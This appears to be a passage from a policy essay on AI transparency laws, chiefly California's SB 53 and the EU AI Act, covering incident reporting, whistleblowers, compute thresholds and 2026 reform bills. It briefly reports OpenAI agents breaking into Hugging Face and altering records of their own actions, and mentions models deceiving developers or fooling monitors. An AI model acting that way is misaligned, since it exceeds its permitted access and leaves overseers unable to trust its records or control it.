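- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage in one incident
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

If a foreign government stole the weights of a company's best model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to tell California.

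The break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the definition too. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state said it did not meet the reporting threshold. Nobody had died, and the damage was far less than $1 billion. The clause on deception seems a closer fit, because some of OpenAI's agents had altered records of their own actions. But it excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour, and it applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether it does, and that judgement determines whether officials receive a report.

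CalMatters (2025) reported a broader complaint that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk omits disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage. The definition excludes many harms that people have already suffered, and after Hugging Face it looks too narrow even for the dangers the law was written to address.

### What only officials see

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, members of the public can report incidents through the same confidential system.

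This duty covers models that outsiders can't test, so it may be the law's most useful addition to what companies already did. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) points out that the law does not specify what information about internal use a company must give. The paper suggests asking how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to make a model fool its monitors. A developer could leave all of this out of its summary and still meet the filing deadline.

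California's public records law does not cover these summaries, incident reports or whistleblower reports. Officials may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. The public will receive only annual summaries that combine the incidents and remove the names.

### Employees who report a danger

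SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

SB 53's whistleblower protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects reports of lawbreaking. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible.

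Employees who do qualify have strong protection. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made a report every month on the investigation, and share reports with directors every quarter. OpenAI's leaders could have learned of the early warnings about its agents through such a channel, if someone had thought the matter serious enough to report.

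### Penalties

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek a fine, which can reach $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. Several violations would cost more, and a public finding that a company had lied about safety could put off customers, but the fine alone is unlikely to influence a decision about a valuable model.

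### What the EU asks for

The AI Act has two levels of duty for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The first, which applies to nearly all of them, requires a provider to keep technical documentation on matters such as a model's architecture, size, training process and computing power, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. The provider must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation and inform businesses, unless the model reaches the second level.

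OpenAI withheld much of this information from its GPT-4 report. European officials can now demand it, but the public still can't. The training summary is public, which matters because OpenAI and DeepSeek both said so little about their data. In the official template, developers list their main datasets and the web domains they used most heavily, generally the top 10% by amount of content. An author could find out that a company had taken a lot of text from a particular site, but usually not whether it had used a particular book. A separate California law has required developers to publish documentation on training data since January 2026.

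The second level is for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add others with a comparable impact. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

The Act states these duties briefly. A Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in the details, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

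Signatories give the AI Office a safety framework and, for each model with systemic risk, a detailed report. According to Charnock and colleagues, the report must cover how the company uses the model to develop and evaluate other models, although the Code doesn't specify which facts to give. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. They have to publish summaries of the framework and reports only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

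Under the Code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. If the Act covers models still in testing, which some lawyers dispute, the five-day limit would have applied to the Hugging Face break-in.

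Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine companies, including for giving false information. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The investigations the Commission is preparing against OpenAI and Anthropic would be the first serious test of these powers.

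| Subject | Practice before the laws | What is now required | What remains optional | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Leading developers published one | California: publish one and follow it. EU Code: keep one and give it to the AI Office | In California, how strict it is | The public in California; the AI Office in full, and sometimes the public in summary |
| Report with a new model | System cards, some of them late | California: summaries of risk tests by release. EU Code: a detailed model report | In California, any test the framework doesn't promise | The public in California; mainly the AI Office in the EU |
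| Serious incidents | Companies chose what to report | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk. EU Code: 2 to 15 days | Near misses and announcements to the public | Officials |
| Internal use of models | A few risk reports, mainly Anthropic's | California: regular summaries of risk assessments. EU Code: a description of use in the model report | A public version, and most of the detail | Officials |
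| Training data | Very little | EU: a public summary and a copyright policy. California: documentation under a separate law | A full list of works | The public |
| Size, design and computing power | Often secret | EU: documentation on request | Publication | Officials |
| Outside evaluation | By invitation | California: say how far outsiders were involved. EU Code: usually required | In California, whether to have one | The public in California; mainly the AI Office in the EU |

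The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but complained that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The law sets minimum reporting requirements for companies like xAI. Apart from the confidential reports, it requires little that Anthropic or OpenAI had not already published.

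### New York and Illinois

Newsom presented SB 53 as a model for other states while the country lacked a federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois have followed, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator with the main job of assessing large developers and publishing an annual report. Illinois has copied California's basic approach. Bommasani and colleagues noted that in June 2025, legislators in New York and Illinois were considering bills that would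 also have required annual outside audits.

### Models below the thresholds

Most of the duties in SB 53 depend on the computation used for each model, so a large frontier developer can still release models that the law barely covers. If a model took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, its developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it or report incidents involving it, though the law encourages reporting those incidents. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models were below this level. It still publishes system cards for them, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

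The whistleblower rules are broader because they refer to foundation models in general, so an employee of a frontier developer is also protected when reporting a danger from a smaller model. The ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk may also apply to models of any size.

According to DeepSeek's figures, the compute used to train V3 was about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. Turning V3 into R1 added little. SB 53 would therefore not have required DeepSeek to publish a safety report with R1, and neither would the EU's rules on systemic risk unless the Commission had designated R1 as a model with systemic risk. A delay like the eight-month wait for R1's safety results could happen again under these laws.

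Another gap is that SB 53 counts the computation used for training and later modifications but doesn't mention the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which the AI Act's introductory text includes. A developer could train a large model using an enormous amount of computing power, then train a small one on its answers. The small model could stay below California's limit even though much of its ability came from the large one. As training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models will fall below any fixed limit.

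Computing power is still a useful test because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but may not know how dangerous the model is until much later. The EU combines a lower threshold with the authority to add particular models, which seems better than California's single threshold.

### California's first year

The published frameworks are the most visible result so far. The public knows much less about what companies have sent to the state. A large developer on the default schedule would have sent at least three summaries about internal use by early December 2026, but the public can't check whether it did or what they contained. Cal OES is due to issue its first annual incident summary by January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review.

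An early accusation of a violation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are supposed to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy (Fortune, 2026). It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and had explained its reading in the model's safety report.

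Fortune reported that the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it. The attorney general's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating. No public case under SB 53 seems to have followed by early December.

The dispute is about one phrase in a document that OpenAI wrote. SB 53 at least let OpenAI's critics ask the attorney general to act, when otherwise they could only have complained. But a company that writes its own rules can leave them ambiguous, and the threat of a fine gives its lawyers a reason to add more ambiguity.

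*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examines how California should apply SB 53. The report, written for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, came out on November 10. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence while AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check what the companies say. The report concludes that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models, better information on serious incidents, and a response to AI that could fully automate AI research.

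SB 53 provides for less verification than the "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2025. The law requires Cal OES to review incident reports, but it gives no official a specific power to inspect a model, repeat a company's tests or send in an auditor. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended legal protection for independent researchers who test models, which SB 53 does not provide. Verification beyond this review will have to come from lawsuits, whistleblowers or later laws.

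Singer and colleagues openly acknowledge how closely connected this field is. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the 2025 report that inspired SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at Cal OES. Their expertise is useful to both employers, but few experts remain who have no connection to either side.

### Pollution, tap water and restaurant grades

Some older disclosure laws have changed what companies do. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. It requires many factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release but doesn't limit the releases, and the government publishes each factory's amounts.

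The first figures from the US Toxics Release Inventory came out in 1989. The economist James Hamilton found that listed companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later showed that the companies whose share prices had fallen the most cut their emissions more than others in the same industries. By 1999, reported releases of the chemicals tracked since 1988 had dropped by nearly half.

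Disclosure alone does not explain the reductions, because Congress also tightened air pollution law in 1990 and the government ran a separate programme of voluntary cuts. Some of the reductions may not have happened. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported cuts did not always appear in the readings. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid also had suspicious patterns of digits.

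Drinking water in Massachusetts allows a cleaner comparison. From 1998, federal rules required larger water suppliers to mail customers an annual report on contaminants and violations. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead estimated that the requirement reduced those suppliers' total violations by 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Customers couldn't easily switch supplier, but they could complain to local officials, and managers presumably disliked sending them bad news.

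Research on Los Angeles restaurants shows the risk of trusting such results too quickly. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% after the county made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. In 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the data and attributed the apparent drop to an unusual salmonella outbreak before the grades began. Ho was a senior adviser on the report that led to SB 53.

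The pollution and water rules produced figures that people could compare across companies or years, and the results reached people who could embarrass a manager or sell shares. SB 53 is weaker on both counts. Each developer chooses its own danger thresholds and tests, so readers can't easily rank two frameworks, and the incident reports are confidential. Outsiders also have no equivalent of an air monitor to check what happens inside an AI company. These precedents suggest that SB 53 will help most with things outsiders can see, such as whether a report came out on time, and much less with how carefully a company watches its internal models.

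### Should disclosure be compulsory?

A reporting mandate can reduce what a company loses by being candid. Suppose three companies are equally strong, and publishing a safety finding costs a company $30 million in lost advantage and gives each of its two rivals information worth $15 million. A company that publishes alone loses the full $30 million, but if all three must publish, each gains $30 million from the other two and breaks even. In practice the leader still loses more than the others, but much less than it would by publishing alone.

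A mandate also covers companies that don't want to build a reputation for safety. Public criticism eventually led xAI to publish a model card, but a developer that cared even less about its reputation could have ignored the criticism. SB 53 also bans misleading statements, so a company that describes its weaknesses honestly is less likely to lose business to one that invents better results.

SB 53 could discourage companies from disclosing more than the minimum, because each additional statement about catastrophic risk is one more for the attorney general to examine. Lawyers may also fill the required reports with every conceivable danger, as they do in a prospectus. Companies show little sign of disclosing less so far, since Anthropic published its risk and incident reports after SB 53 took effect. The law's exemption for good-faith statements probably makes companies less reluctant to disclose.

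Cost is a weaker objection, at least in California. At the efficiency and rental price that DeepSeek reported, reaching the state's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations would cost about $160 million, so no ordinary start-up would cross it. The EU's rules cover much smaller models. The Commission generally treats a model that can generate text, images or video as general-purpose from 10²³ calculations, which would cost about $160,000 at the same rate. The duties at that level are lighter, but they would still be a noticeable burden for a ten-person company.

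A more serious problem is that the rules are going out of date. SB 53 passed in 2025, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not meet its threshold, and its definition of an incident did not cover the first major one. The American Enterprise Institute argues that lawmakers should start with transparency because detailed technical rules would go out of date even sooner. The state's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

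Companies also dislike following different rules in each state. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* notes that Anthropic supported SB 53 early but said it would prefer a consistent federal approach. SB 53 partly allows for this, since Cal OES can let companies meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, and the whole law would no longer apply if Congress overrode it. A federal standard with strong reporting rules would be simpler for everyone, but if Congress only blocked state laws, the public would be left with the accord and whatever companies chose to publish.

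### California reconsiders

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI may have learned from the incident, but it was also facing a subpoena and had reason to want a say in the next version of the law.

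In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a way to shut down dangerous models, which had been part of the bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The administration published the resulting recommendations on November 18. It proposed that the state, rather than the companies, set the minimum standards, and called for independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). By then, California had passed two laws setting up a framework for independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors.

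On December 7, legislators introduced bills based on these ideas. *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) noted that they were reopening SB 53 less than a year after it took effect. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports AB 1, writes in *RTFB* (2026) that it would lower the threshold to 10²⁵ calculations. The bill would also place evaluators inside large developers. Unlike with METR at Anthropic, the state would assign these evaluators, so a company could not avoid a critical one by choosing another.

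A second bill, SB 27, would require independently verified monthly public reports on how developers divide their computing power between research, customers and reducing risk. Outsiders could compare the figures in these reports, as they can with the pollution inventory. The bill would also let the state limit the computing power that companies use for frontier research, which makes it far more contentious than a reporting law.

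Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft of a federal AI law would override state laws on model development for three years, which could make both California bills irrelevant. Nobody had formally introduced the draft when the bills appeared, and the next Congress begins on January 3.
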